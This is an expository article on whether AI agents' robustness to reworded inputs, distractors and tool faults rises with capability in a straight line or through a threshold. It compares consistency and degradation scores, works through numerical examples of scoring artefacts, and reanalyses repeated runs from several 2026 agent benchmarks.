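# Whether AI agent robustness rises with capability through a threshold or in a straight line, and how to test it

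## What is measured as capability, perturbation and consistency

In robustness testing, an AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, often calling software tools and reading their output. Its robustness is how well its results hold up when something changes that shouldn't affect them, such as the wording of a request or the layout of a document. Developers mostly test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known solutions, and report the share the agent gets right.

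That share comes from one wording and one environment. If a high benchmark score could still stand in for a robustness test, it would save a good deal of money. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 25 tasks with twelve disturbed versions, so every model needed 300 runs per benchmark on top of the ordinary 25.

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that a model's capability score largely indicates its robustness. In their view, a model that has mastered a task answers consistently however the question is presented, so researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness separately. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, accept this only for an agent that is always right, which is trivially consistent. Current agents are far from always right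 on realistic tasks, and two imperfect agents with the same score can fail very differently. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks, which a developer can identify and exclude, while the other fails on a new set each time.

The two groups disagree about some facts, but part of their disagreement comes from measuring different things on different systems, so the definitions matter more than usual. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions may not extend to tool use.

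### Agents, scaffolds and cells

The term "agent" has no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which requires the model to direct its own process and tool use. Used loosely, the term covers both a program that makes one tool call and one that pursues a goal through many steps.

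A scaffold is the software and prompt format that runs a model as an agent. With chain-of-thought, the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. ReAct adds actions and observations, so the model writes a thought, takes an action such as a search, reads the result and continues. The same model can behave differently under different scaffolds because the scaffold determines what input the model receives and when.

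In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) count runs under both scaffolds as agent runs. Their tasks are school arithmetic (the GSM8K benchmark), competition mathematics (MATH) and questions that require facts from several documents (HotpotQA). A chain-of-thought run on an arithmetic problem is close to ordinary question answering, whereas some of the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested change flight bookings and issue refunds. Evidence about the first kind of system may not apply to the second.

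Zhang and Guo call one combination of model, benchmark and scaffold a cell. Ten models on three benchmarks under two scaffolds make 60 cells, and eight more configurations bring the total to 68. Each cell is one point on a plot of consistency against capability.

### Perturbations

A perturbation is a controlled change to the input or the environment that leaves the task's goal and correct solution unchanged. A paraphrase replaces "cancel my subscription" with "end my plan". A formatting change might turn the date 2025-01-15 in a database reply into Jan 15, 2025. Xu and colleagues give an example of a distractor in which the tester inserts the history of an unrelated login bug into a coding task. A tool fault is a failure in the systems around the agent, such as a search call that returns "service unavailable". A robust agent tries again or looks elsewhere, while a brittle one concludes that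 there were no results. Rabanser and colleagues inject such faults into tool calls with 20 percent probability.

Researchers need to check that each rewrite keeps the solution the same, because a model that correctly answers an accidentally changed question will look unstable. Zhang and Guo use a second language model to judge whether each paraphrase or synonym swap still leads to the same answer. For reordering, formatting and distractors, a simpler program checks that the numbers, units and question words are still present.

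Xu and colleagues stretch the condition further than most, because some of their perturbations delete information that the agent needs. In one task about a corporate acquisition, they remove the acquirer's trading multiple (a valuation ratio) from the notes. The correct answer is still 5,871.6 million dollars, but the agent can reach it only by asking for the missing figure. Asking for missing information is a fair skill to test in an agent that will work with real clients, but it differs from ignoring a paraphrase, so a drop in performance on such tasks is weak evidence of sensitivity to wording.

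### Three properties that share the name robustness

Researchers use "robustness", and its near-synonym "reliability", for at least three properties.

One meaning of robustness is giving the same answer to reworded or reformatted input. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues define it this way, and Zhang and Guo measure its opposite. The more precise word is consistency, which does not imply correctness, since a model that gives the same wrong answer to every version of a question is perfectly consistent on it.

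Consistency can also mean reaching the same outcome when the identical task is run again. Rabanser and colleagues use the word only in this sense, which can cause confusion. They run each task five times, compute (2p − 1)² from the share p of successful runs, and average over tasks. An agent that succeeds in three of five runs scores 0.04 on that task, while an agent that succeeds in all five or fails in all five scores 1. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) documents such consistent failure in agents that commit to the same wrong answer run after run on hard tasks. Other testers count successes directly. The survey *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025) contrasts pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts, with the stricter pass^k, which requires success in all k.

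The remaining property is maintaining the success rate under disturbance. An agent has it if it solves nearly as many tasks with reworded instructions or failing tools as without them, even if its individual answers change. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) measures repeated runs, task perturbations and infrastructure faults on three separate axes, so at least a good result on one does not mask a bad result on another.

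These properties are hard to separate in an experiment because inconsistency can look like sensitivity to perturbation. If a model changes its answer in one out of ten identical reruns, a single run on harmlessly paraphrased tasks will seem to show that the paraphrasing changed about one answer in ten. Rabanser and colleagues point out that server load and rounding in parallel arithmetic still introduce variation when the sampling temperature (the control on how randomly a model picks its words) is set to zero. Xu and colleagues record a single run per version of each task. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues include two temperature settings among their perturbations, so their score combines sensitivity to wording with sampling noise by design. The obvious remedy is to rerun the original task several times and measure how often the answer changes.

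### Capability on the task and capability in general

"More capable" has two meanings in this literature, and they can rank the same models in opposite orders.

Capability on the task is the model's accuracy, or average score, on the benchmark. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues use this measure. In their main analysis, they treat all 24 configurations of each question as equally original and average over them, so the capability and consistency figures come from the same outputs. This measure is relevant because it captures how well the model does the task being tested, but it also means that capability and consistency are partly linked by arithmetic. The strength of that link depends heavily on the choice of score.

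A general index averages over many benchmarks, most of them unrelated to the task at hand. Xu and colleagues use the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, taking the highest published score in each model family because their records do not include the reasoning-effort setting for every model. Such an index is independent of the robustness runs, but it can be a poor measure of capability on the task. Kimi-K3 scores eight points higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the index, yet it scores 40 to DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 88 on the undisturbed version of APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in banking, consulting and corporate law.

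Zhang and Guo's classification falls somewhere between the two. They sort models into tiers such as "weak" and "strong" by average accuracy on their own benchmarks. A claim that robustness rises with capability therefore means little unless we know which capability was measured.

### Four scores

The inconsistency rate, as Zhang and Guo define it, compares each variant with the model's own original answer:

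inconsistency rate = variants whose answer differs from the original answer ÷ all variants

They compute the rate of changed answers separately for each type of perturbation and then average the rates. Correctness is ignored, so a change from a wrong answer to a right one counts like any other. AgentDiff's main result is the average rate for rewordings minus the average rate for changes of presentation, so a model that is very unstable under both can have a gap of zero.

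All-variants agreement is the measure that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues call output consistency:

all-variants agreement = questions with the same answer on every version ÷ all questions

A question fails if even one version deviates, so agreement across 24 versions is a much stricter standard than agreement across four. Rates from studies that use different numbers of versions are therefore not comparable.

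The other two scores concern success. Let C be the accuracy on the original ("clean") tasks and P the accuracy on the perturbed ones, both in percent:

absolute degradation = C − P, in percentage points

relative degradation = 100 × (C − P) ÷ C, in percent of the clean score

Xu and colleagues plot the relative drop against capability, because a model with a low clean score can lose only a few points and would otherwise look robust. A model that drops from 20 percent to 10 loses the same ten points as one that drops from 60 to 50, but it loses half its score. Rabanser and colleagues use the ratio P ÷ C, which carries the same information except that they cap it at 1, so an agent that improves under perturbation counts as unaffected.

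### Ten questions, three variants

A hypothetical test has ten questions, each with a paraphrase, a reformatted version and a version containing a distractor, for a total of ten originals and 30 variants. Models A and B both answer the first six originals correctly and the last four incorrectly, so each would have a benchmark score of 60 percent.

Model A answers questions 1 to 5 correctly in every version. It gets question 6 right in the original and wrong in all three variants. For each of questions 7 to 10, it gives the same wrong answer in every version.

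Model B answers the original question and all its variants correctly only on questions 1 to 3. On questions 4 to 6, it gets one variant right and two wrong. Its original answers to questions 7 to 10 are wrong. On 7 and 8 it gives a new wrong answer for every variant, and on 9 and 10 it repeats its original mistake.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on originals (C) | 6 of 10 = 60% | 6 of 10 = 60% |
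| Accuracy on variants (P) | 15 of 30 = 50% | 12 of 30 = 40% |
| Inconsistency rate | 3 of 30 = 10% | 12 of 30 = 40% |
| All-variants agreement | 9 of 10 = 90% | 5 of 10 = 50% |
| Absolute degradation | 10 points | 20 points |
| Relative degradation | 16.7% | 33.3% |

Model B does worse than model A on all four scores, with twice the degradation and four times the inconsistency rate. Half of its changed answers are on questions 7 and 8, which it got wrong even without the perturbation, so those changes don't affect its success rate.

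If the three new answers that model B gives to question 7 were correct, its accuracy on the variants would rise to 15 of 30, and its degradation would equal model A's, at 10 points or 16.7 percent, because gains on that question would offset losses on others. Its inconsistency rate would still be 40 percent and its agreement 50 percent, because those answers would still differ from the one it gave first. That inconsistency might not matter to a company that only counts completed tasks, but it probably would to one whose customers tell each other who got a refund.

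### Held-out models and pre-registered partitions

A held-out model is one whose results played no part in forming a hypothesis. Researchers use it to check whether a pattern seen in other models also appears in it. Zhang and Guo kept qwen2.5-14B-Instruct out of their panel of ten models for this purpose.

A partition is a rule that sorts cells into groups, such as capable models on tractable tasks (tasks within the models' reach) and all other cells. Researchers pre-register a partition by recording the rule, its cut-offs and the planned analysis before they see the test data. This is meant to stop them from shifting the boundary, knowingly or not, until the groups happen to differ.

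## What a threshold claim and a linear claim each predict

Fixing a boundary in advance is only useful if behaviour changes at that boundary. *When Do LLM Agents Treat Surface Noise Differently from Semantic Noise?* (Zhang and Guo, 2026), an earlier version of the AgentDiff paper, argues that it does. Under the heading "Threshold gate, not linear ramp", it retracts their previous claim of a linear relation between a cell's accuracy and the gap between its two inconsistency rates. Because this gap is a difference between two kinds of instability, a threshold in it need not be a threshold in consistency itself.

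Ashury-Tahan and colleagues measure consistency and fit a straight line to it with a slope of 1.05. They also write that "once models master a task, robustness emerges naturally", which sounds more like a threshold. Neither description is precise enough for a reader to work out how consistent a model with a given score should be, so each claim needs an equation.

### Five shapes

Let x be capability on a scale from 0 to 100, measured for now by either task accuracy or a general index. Let R be all-variants agreement, in percent, and let t be the supposed threshold.

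straight line: R = a + b·x

step: R = a up to t, and a + j above t

hinge: R = a + b·max(0, x − t)

S-curve: R = a + j ÷ (1 + e^(−k(x − t)))

no relation: R = a

The other letters are constants, set separately for each shape: a is a starting level, b a slope, j the height of a rise and k its steepness. This hinge is flat up to t. The paper *chngpt* (Fong, Huang and colleagues, 2017), which describes software for fitting threshold models to medical data, uses "segmented" for a line that slopes before t and changes slope at t. *First-passage-based boundary estimation in functional data* also calls that version a "hinge", so it's worth checking which one a claim is about.

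The table gives R for one choice of constants, with t at 60.

| Shape | x = 30 | x = 58 | x = 60 | x = 62 | x = 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (a = 17.5, b = 0.75) | 40 | 61 | 62.5 | 64 | 85 |
| Step (a = 40, j = 45) | 40 | 40 | 40 | 85 | 85 |
| Hinge (a = 40, b = 1.5) | 40 | 40 | 40 | 43 | 85 |
| S-curve (a = 40, j = 45, k = 0.2) | 40 | 58 | 62.5 | 67 | 85 |
| No relation (a = 62.5) | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 |

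A study that compared a model at 30 with a model at 90 would find agreement of 40 and 85 percent under all four rising shapes. The conclusion that more capable models are steadier would be true, but it would rule out only the last row. Rank correlations have the same limitation. Xu and colleagues report Spearman's correlation, which uses only the order of the models and equals 1 for any curve that rises throughout, whether straight or bent.

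The shape of the relationship affects what a buyer can conclude from a score. If it is linear, each extra point of score brings three-quarters of a point of agreement, whether the model moves from 30 to 31 or from 89 to 90. A regulator can still set a minimum score, but a straight line gives no reason to put it at 60 rather than 65.

If robustness rises in a step at 60, a buyer could use 60 as a pass mark. Paying more for a model at 90 than for one at 62 would bring no extra steadiness. But if x is accuracy on a 100-question benchmark, a score of 62 has a standard error of about five points, so the model's true accuracy could be below 60, and the buyer can't tell whether to expect 40 or 85 percent agreement.

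If the relationship is a hinge that bends at a capability score of 60, choosing the higher-scoring of two models below 60 gains no steadiness, and a model just above 60 is only slightly steadier than those below it. A regulator who mistook the bend for a pass mark would approve a model at 62 that changes its answer on more than half the questions.

On the S-curve, the effect of an extra capability point depends on the model's starting score. Moving from 55 to 65 raises agreement from 52 to 73 percent, while moving from 75 to 90 raises it only from 83 to 85. The relation would look close to a straight line in a study whose models all scored between 55 and 65, and would almost disappear in one whose models all scored above 80. With a large k, the curve is practically a step. Fong and colleagues use a steep logistic curve in place of a step to speed up their calculations, and they consider a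 jump a useful approximation of some processes that change quickly but continuously. So someone who claims a threshold may mean only that the curve is steep.

If robustness is unrelated to capability, the buyer has to test every model. This may be necessary even if the two are related, because individual models can fall far from the curve. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by one point in accuracy on BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, but the larger model was consistent on 78 percent of the questions and the smaller on 56 percent.

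### What the threshold is a threshold in

A threshold in general capability would be a property of the model, so a model that passed it would become robust on every task, and one certificate could cover all its uses.

Alternatively, robustness may depend on capability relative to the task's difficulty. A model would then cross a separate threshold for each task, and certifying it as robust at sorting film reviews would not show that it is robust at graduate physics. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) already models benchmark scores this way, as an S-curve in C − D, the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty. The score is 50 percent when the two are equal.

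Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, work with single coding tasks and add a term for the scaffold:

probability of success = σ(model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty)

Here σ is the S-curve that runs from 0 to 1. They tested the sum on new pairings of models and scaffolds already seen separately. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, it ranked a random success above a random failure about 93 percent of the time, against 85 percent for a baseline that used only each task's average solve rate. If consistency follows the same sum, a better scaffold could carry an agent over the threshold without any change to the model, and a general index of models would not reflect the improvement. Both groups modelled success, not consistency, so it is an assumption that consistency follows the sum.

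Capability could also interact with tractability, affecting robustness only on tractable tasks. Zhang and Guo restate their finding this way, counting school arithmetic and multi-document questions as tractable and competition mathematics as intractable. A buyer would then need to know both the model's capability score and whether the task is tractable.

For example, a weak model might have capability 40 and a strong one 80, while an easy task might have difficulty 30 and a hard one 70.

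| The model is steady if | Weak, easy | Weak, hard | Strong, easy | Strong, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| its capability exceeds 60 | no | no | yes | yes |
| its capability exceeds the task's difficulty | yes | no | yes | yes |
| its capability exceeds 60 and the task is tractable | no | no | yes | no |

The rules predict different results only for the weak model on the easy task and the strong model on the hard task, which make up half of the table. A study that leaves out those combinations can't decide between the rules, however many runs it adds elsewhere.

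Some evidence already counts against a purely general threshold. The nine models that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested were each consistent on 81 to 94 percent of film reviews in the IMDB benchmark, but as a group they were least consistent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. If a single general threshold determined robustness, the same models should not be consistent on one benchmark and inconsistent on another.

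Evidence from tool-using agents also fits relative thresholds poorly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are one point apart on the general index that Xu and colleagues use, but on APEX-Agents, Pro lost 4.4 percent of its clean score under perturbation and Flash lost 46.6 percent. A threshold in general capability could explain this gap if it fell between the two models, but then they should also differ sharply on Toolathlon, a benchmark of work across several software applications. Pro lost 24.7 percent there and Flash lost 23.6 percent. Capability relative to the task doesn't explain the APEX-Agents result either, because Flash had the higher clean score, 88 to 84. With only 25 tasks per benchmark, some of these differences may be noise.

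### How thresholds in single questions add up to a line

Robustness can have a threshold on each question but not on the benchmark as a whole. Suppose every question has a difficulty between 0 and 100. If the difficulty is below a model's ability, the model answers all versions of the question correctly. On harder questions, its answers vary between versions and are all wrong. Agreement on each question then jumps when the model's ability passes that question's difficulty, and agreement across the benchmark equals the share of questions with difficulty below the model's ability.

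Suppose there are three benchmarks with ten questions each. The first has difficulties spread evenly at 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95. The second has difficulties bunched at 55, 56, 57 and so on up to 64. The third has five questions with difficulties between 18 and 22 and five with difficulties between 78 and 82.

| Model's ability | 30 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 30% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 90% |
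| Bunched near 60 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Two clusters | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The models follow the same rule in every row, but the evenly spread benchmark would show a straight line and the bunched one a threshold near 60. Someone using the benchmark with two clusters might conclude that capability makes no difference, at least until they tested a model at 90. Whether benchmark consistency jumps or rises in a straight line is therefore weak evidence about whether anything in the models changed suddenly.

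In general, the curve is steep wherever many questions have about the same difficulty. Ho and colleagues interpret the steepness of their benchmark curves as reflecting how widely the task difficulties are spread.

Real benchmarks come in both kinds. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimated the difficulty of each question in 25 benchmarks, based on which models solved it and how capable those models were. In ten of the benchmarks, the questions would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the difficulty range to be evenly spread. Many benchmarks also had large gaps in difficulty with no questions. These estimates measure how hard questions are to solve, and a question that is easy to solve might still be easy to disturb, so the curves for consistency could differ. Still, it would be surprising if every benchmark produced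 the same shape.

The shape of the plot also depends on what the horizontal axis measures. In the example, a model is right on exactly the questions where it is consistent, so its accuracy equals its agreement. Plotting agreement against accuracy on the same benchmark therefore gives a straight line with a slope of 1, even for the bunched questions. If models also got 5 percent of their answers to the harder questions right by luck, the slope would be 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05.

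Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found the same slope. The match is probably a coincidence, because a guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time, and their models were less consistent than the example predicts (on IMDB, they were 95 to 97 percent accurate but 81 to 94 percent consistent). Still, their linear result doesn't rule out thresholds on individual questions.

A general index avoids this arithmetic link, but its units are somewhat arbitrary. Ho and colleagues find that their index rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of a model's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. If consistency rose in a straight line with the index, it would gain the same amount with each doubling of the time horizon, so its curve would flatten when plotted against hours. Anyone who claims a straight line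 therefore has to specify the scale, but a true step is still a step on any scale that keeps the models in the same order.

### What would count against each claim

The linear claim becomes doubtful if models on either side of some point repeatedly differ by much more than the slope allows. In the table of shapes, models at 58 and 62 should differ by three points under the line and by 45 under the step. One such pair wouldn't be enough, because the two gpt-oss models differ by 22 points with almost the same accuracy. A long flat stretch in the middle of the range would also count against the line, but flattening near the top would not, because agreement can't exceed 100 percent.

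It would be evidence against a step if steadiness kept rising among the models above the threshold, or if several models near it had intermediate values. Zhang and Guo looked for a continued rise in their gap. The gap's correlation with accuracy was 0.32 across all 34 cells and 0.13 among the 19 with accuracy of at least 65 percent. Both a step and a line predict a drop like this. On a line, the correlation falls because the trend is smaller over a narrower range of capability while the scatter stays the same. The slope is more informative, since a line would have the same slope in both groups.

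A flat-then-rising hinge is wrong if robustness already rises with capability below the bend. The S-curve is harder to refute because it can closely resemble a step or a line, so its supporters should specify its steepness and midpoint before they test new models. The claim that capability and robustness are unrelated fails if the same correlation keeps appearing with new models and new tasks.

A model that has mastered a task but still answers inconsistently would be evidence against a threshold relative to difficulty. gpt-oss-20b looks like such a case on BoolQ, where it had 94 percent accuracy but 56 percent agreement. Setting the cutoff for mastery at 97 percent would explain this result, but the threshold claim can't be tested if the cutoff moves after each counterexample.

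The interaction claim would be wrong if greater capability also made models steadier on tasks labelled intractable. But if "tractable" only means that current models do well on a task, competition mathematics will become tractable as models improve, and the interaction claim will turn into a claim about a threshold relative to difficulty. Testers can distinguish the two claims only if they label the tasks beforehand and keep those labels when a stronger model arrives.

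## How the choice of score can produce a threshold

Even a threshold that someone predicted in advance can come from the scoring rule rather than the models. Some rules turn steady improvement into a sudden jump, and others give a weak model and a strong one the same score. Knowing what each score would be if success were a matter of chance helps identify these cases.

### What chance alone gives

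Suppose all tasks are equally hard and every run succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in the other runs. Two runs of a task disagree in outcome if one succeeds and the other fails, which can happen in two ways:

chance that two runs disagree in outcome = 2p(1 − p)

The chance that two independent runs of the same task give different results is 2p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate. This is 18 percent when p is 10 percent and also when p is 90 percent, so a model that nearly always fails gets the same steadiness score as one that nearly always succeeds. A study of models with success rates spread evenly between those two values would find no correlation between capability and steadiness.

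Comparing answers instead of outcomes can remove the symmetry. If a task has so many possible wrong answers that no two runs ever share one, two runs match only when both are right, so they differ with probability 1 − p². Two runs of the weak model now differ 99 percent of the time, and two runs of the strong model 19 percent. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the first formula still applies. The same two models could therefore look equally steady on yes-or-no questions and very different on arithmetic.

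Requiring success on every version of a question has a stronger effect. If an agent succeeds on each of k versions independently with probability p, it succeeds on all of them with probability p^k.

| Success rate per run (p) | 10% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two runs differ in outcome | 18% | 50% | 32% | 18% | 10% | 2% |
| Two answers differ, if no wrong answer repeats | 99% | 75% | 36% | 19% | 10% | 2% |
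| All 3 versions succeed | 0.1% | 13% | 51% | 73% | 86% | 97% |
| All 24 versions succeed | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 8% | 29% | 79% |

In the last row, raising p from 80 to 90 percent adds less than eight points of success on all versions, while raising it from 90 to 99 percent adds 71. Anyone who plotted this would probably draw a threshold somewhere above 90 percent, although the only change in the models there is that they kept improving. Where the bend appears depends on the number of versions. Success on all versions reaches 50 percent at p = 79 percent with three versions and at p = 97 percent with 24.

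Real questions differ in difficulty, which makes the bend less sharp. If a model always gets 80 of 100 questions right and always gets the other 20 wrong, it succeeds on all 24 versions of 80 percent of the questions. A model with an independent 80 percent chance on each version has the same accuracy but succeeds on all 24 versions of only 0.5 percent of them. Most models fall in between. On film reviews, the models that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested were 95 to 97 percent accurate, for which the chance calculation gives 29 to 48 percent agreement across 24 versions. They reached 81 to 94 percent, so their errors must have been concentrated on particular reviews. Raising accuracy to the 24th power therefore describes that benchmark poorly, and the spread of errors across questions needs to be checked before a threshold in all-variants agreement is attributed to the scoring.

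### Ceilings, floors and division by the clean score

Degradation scores also bend, but because a success rate can't go below 0 or above 100 percent. Suppose a perturbation divides every model's odds of success by three. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 75 percent success rate is odds of 3 to 1.) Measured by odds, all models are equally sensitive to it.

| Clean score | Perturbed score | Absolute degradation | Relative degradation |
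|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6% | 6.4 points | 64% |
| 25% | 10% | 15 points | 60% |
| 50% | 25% | 25 points | 50% |
| 75% | 50% | 25 points | 33% |
| 90% | 75% | 15 points | 17% |
| 99% | 97% | 2 points | 2% |

As capability rises, absolute degradation rises and then falls. Someone who tested only weak models would conclude that capability makes agents more fragile, and someone who tested only strong ones would conclude the opposite. Relative degradation falls throughout, slowly at first and then quickly, so there appears to be a threshold somewhere above 50 percent. Whether these models are equally robust depends on what the reader cares about. A customer of the 99 percent model does see fewer failures, but the plot wouldn't be evidence that the stronger models had learned to ignore the perturbation.

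The gap between two inconsistency rates in AgentDiff has a similar limit. If a model hardly ever changes its answer, both rates are near zero, so the gap between them must be near zero too.

Dividing by the clean score also adds noise. Suppose a model's true success rate is 60 percent with or without perturbation, and it scores exactly 60 percent on the perturbed tasks. On a benchmark of 25 tasks, its clean score has a standard error of about ten points, so neither 17 nor 13 successes would be surprising. With 17, the clean score is 68 percent and the relative degradation is 12 percent. With 13, the clean score is 52 percent and the relative degradation is −15 percent, which would look like an improvement.

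If the horizontal axis is accuracy on the same clean run used to measure degradation, a lucky clean run makes a model appear both more capable and less robust. Noise alone then produces a trend in which robustness falls with capability. When accuracy and agreement come from the same set of answers, noise produces the opposite trend, because an easy sample of questions raises both. Xu and colleagues take capability from a general index, so luck in their clean scores affects only the vertical axis. A tester who prefers task accuracy can get the same protection by using half of the clean runs for the horizontal axis and the other half to calculate degradation.

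Capping the ratio at 1, as Rabanser and colleagues do, biases it downward. The two results above give ratios of 0.88 and 1.15, and the cap cuts the second to 1. Their average is then 0.94, although the model is perfectly robust. The bias is larger for weak agents because a few lucky or unlucky tasks change a low clean score by a larger proportion. The cap can therefore make robustness seem to rise with capability.

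### A consistency formula that counts unanimous tasks

Rabanser and colleagues want their scores to separate reliability from capability. In their preprint of February 2026, they tried to do this for repeated runs by dividing the variance of a task's outcomes by the largest variance possible at its success rate:

outcome consistency of a task = 1 − s² ÷ (p(1 − p) + ε)

Here p is the share of the task's K runs that succeed, s² is the sample variance of the outcomes (1 for success, 0 for failure), and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The agent's score is the average over tasks.

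For outcomes that can only be 0 or 1, the success rate fixes the variance completely:

s² = K ÷ (K − 1) × p(1 − p)

Dividing by p(1 − p) therefore cancels everything that depends on p. A task with both successes and failures gets 1 − K ÷ (K − 1), or −1 ÷ (K − 1), which is −0.25 for five runs. The value is the same whether the agent succeeds once, three times or four times out of five. A task on which all runs agree has zero variance and gets 1. If u is the share of such unanimous tasks, the agent's score with five runs is

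outcome consistency = 1.25u − 0.25

So the formula only counts unanimous tasks, on a stretched scale. Its result can also be negative, although the preprint gives a range of 0 to 1 for all its scores.

The score still depends on capability. If tasks are equally hard and runs are independent, the chance that all five runs of a task agree is p⁵ + (1 − p)⁵, where p is the success rate. Outcome consistency is then about −0.17 when p is 50 percent, 0.16 at 80 percent, 0.49 at 90 percent and 0.94 at 99 percent. An agent that improves from three successes in five runs to four on every task does not raise its score, but the score rises a lot once the agent starts to succeed in all five.

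The other score for repeated runs, (2p − 1)², is smoother. It equals 1 minus twice the disagreement rate, 2p(1 − p), so it distinguishes three successes from four. But it has the same symmetry, so agents with success rates of 10 and 90 percent both get 0.64, apart from a small upward bias when there are few runs.

Neither problem overturns the general finding of Rabanser and colleagues that reliability has improved much less than accuracy, because outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of their overall reliability score. Both problems do matter to anyone who plots outcome consistency alone against capability to look for a threshold.

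A correction that does what they intended has to compare tasks with each other. Let D be the average chance that two runs of the same task differ in outcome, and let P be the success rate over all tasks:

chance-corrected consistency = 1 − D ÷ (2P(1 − P))

The intraclass correlation is 1 for an agent that always succeeds on six tasks in ten and always fails on the rest, and 0 for an agent that has a 60 percent chance on every task. Both values are also possible at a 90 percent success rate, so the success rate alone does not determine the score. One weakness is that almost any agent will get a high value on a benchmark whose tasks are all either trivial or hopeless.

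### Repeated runs in ShellBench

In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) report enough repeated runs to try these calculations on. They built 100 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip or replying to a clinic, from more than ten million user requests. Most tasks gave the agent a hundred or more files, some out of date. The team ran twelve models in five scaffolds, which they call harnesses, at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each task. One model did not run in one scaffold, which left 53,100 graded runs.

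All-or-nothing grading already affects the score of a single attempt. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion for the task, and the 90 tasks graded by a language model have a median of 7.5 criteria. In one task, the agent must find a restaurant that four friends can all reach, afford and eat at, and name the files it based its decision on. The agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts but met all nine criteria in only 152. In 331 attempts, the only failure was in naming the files.

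Koc and colleagues also rescored the same benchmark submissions without the criteria about naming sources and avoiding stale information, which changed the shape of the results as well as their level. On the full criteria, GPT-6 Luna passes 18.8 percent of attempts, Muse Wonder 1.0 passes 39.7 percent and GPT-6 Astra passes 62.5 percent, an almost even rise. On the reduced criteria, they pass 38.4, 60.9 and 74.7 percent. The gap between Luna and Muse Wonder grows slightly, from 20.9 points to 22.5, while the gap between Muse Wonder and Astra shrinks from 22.8 to 13.8, so the rise flattens at the top.

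The repeated attempts show how far a real agent's results are from the chance calculation. GPT-6 Astra passed at least one of three attempts on 75.1 percent of tasks and all three on 48.8 percent. The other observed values in the table follow from these figures.

| GPT-6 Astra, three attempts per task | Observed | Equally hard tasks, independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Passes all three | 48.8% | 24.4% |
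| Passes one or two | 26.3% | 70.3% |
| Fails all three | 24.9% | 5.3% |
| Two attempts differ in outcome | 17.5% | 46.9% |

Astra passed all three attempts twice as often as chance predicts and failed all three almost five times as often. Differences between scaffolds explain almost none of this, since calculating the baseline separately for each scaffold only raises it from 24.4 to 24.7 percent. The main reason is presumably that some tasks are much easier for Astra than others. Its chance-corrected consistency is 1 − 17.5 ÷ 46.9, or about 0.63.

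Even with this excess, Astra could be inconsistent on more than a third of the tasks. The observed figures all fit an agent that always passes 42 percent of the tasks, never passes 22 percent, and passes each of the remaining 36 percent slightly more than half the time. Other mixtures fit too, since three attempts give little information about a single task.

Grading errors can raise or lower the excess. When Koc and colleagues had the automated judge grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. Such noise makes an agent look less consistent than it is. A judge that wrongly fails the same task every time makes the agent look more consistent, because the task then looks like a steady failure. Human annotators disagreed with the judge on 16 of the 80 failed criteria they checked, so some of Astra's steady failures may be repeated grading errors.

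The same calculation for all twelve models shows how easily a threshold appears. The last column gives the excess as a fraction of the largest possible excess, which an agent would reach if its three attempts at each task either all passed or all failed.

| Models | Pass one attempt | Pass all three | Chance baseline | Excess | Share of possible excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weakest | 19–21% | 8–9% | about 1% | 7–8 points | 33–43% |
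| Middle six | 35–47% | 19–29% | 4–11% | 13–19 points | 39–52% |
| Leading four | 59–63% | 45–49% | 20–24% | 23–25 points | 59–64% |

Someone could use these runs to argue for a gradual rise, a threshold or a decline, depending on how they score the excess. The excess rises from group to group when measured in points. As a share of the possible excess, it barely changes between the lower two groups and then increases, which looks like a step. It falls relative to the baseline, from about twelve times the baseline for GPT-6 Luna to about equal to it for Astra.

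The step is the most interesting of these because it remains after correcting for both the floor and the ceiling. However, no model has a single-attempt pass rate between 48 and 58 percent, where the step would have to be, so a smooth rise fits about as well. The three attempts also repeat an identical task, so they don't show whether the leading models are more robust to rewording.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

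Researchers had already argued over the same kind of artefact in model capabilities. In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported emergent abilities, such as multi-step reasoning, that are missing in small models and appear suddenly in larger ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an ability as emergent if performance stays at the level of random guessing up to a certain scale and then rises well above it.

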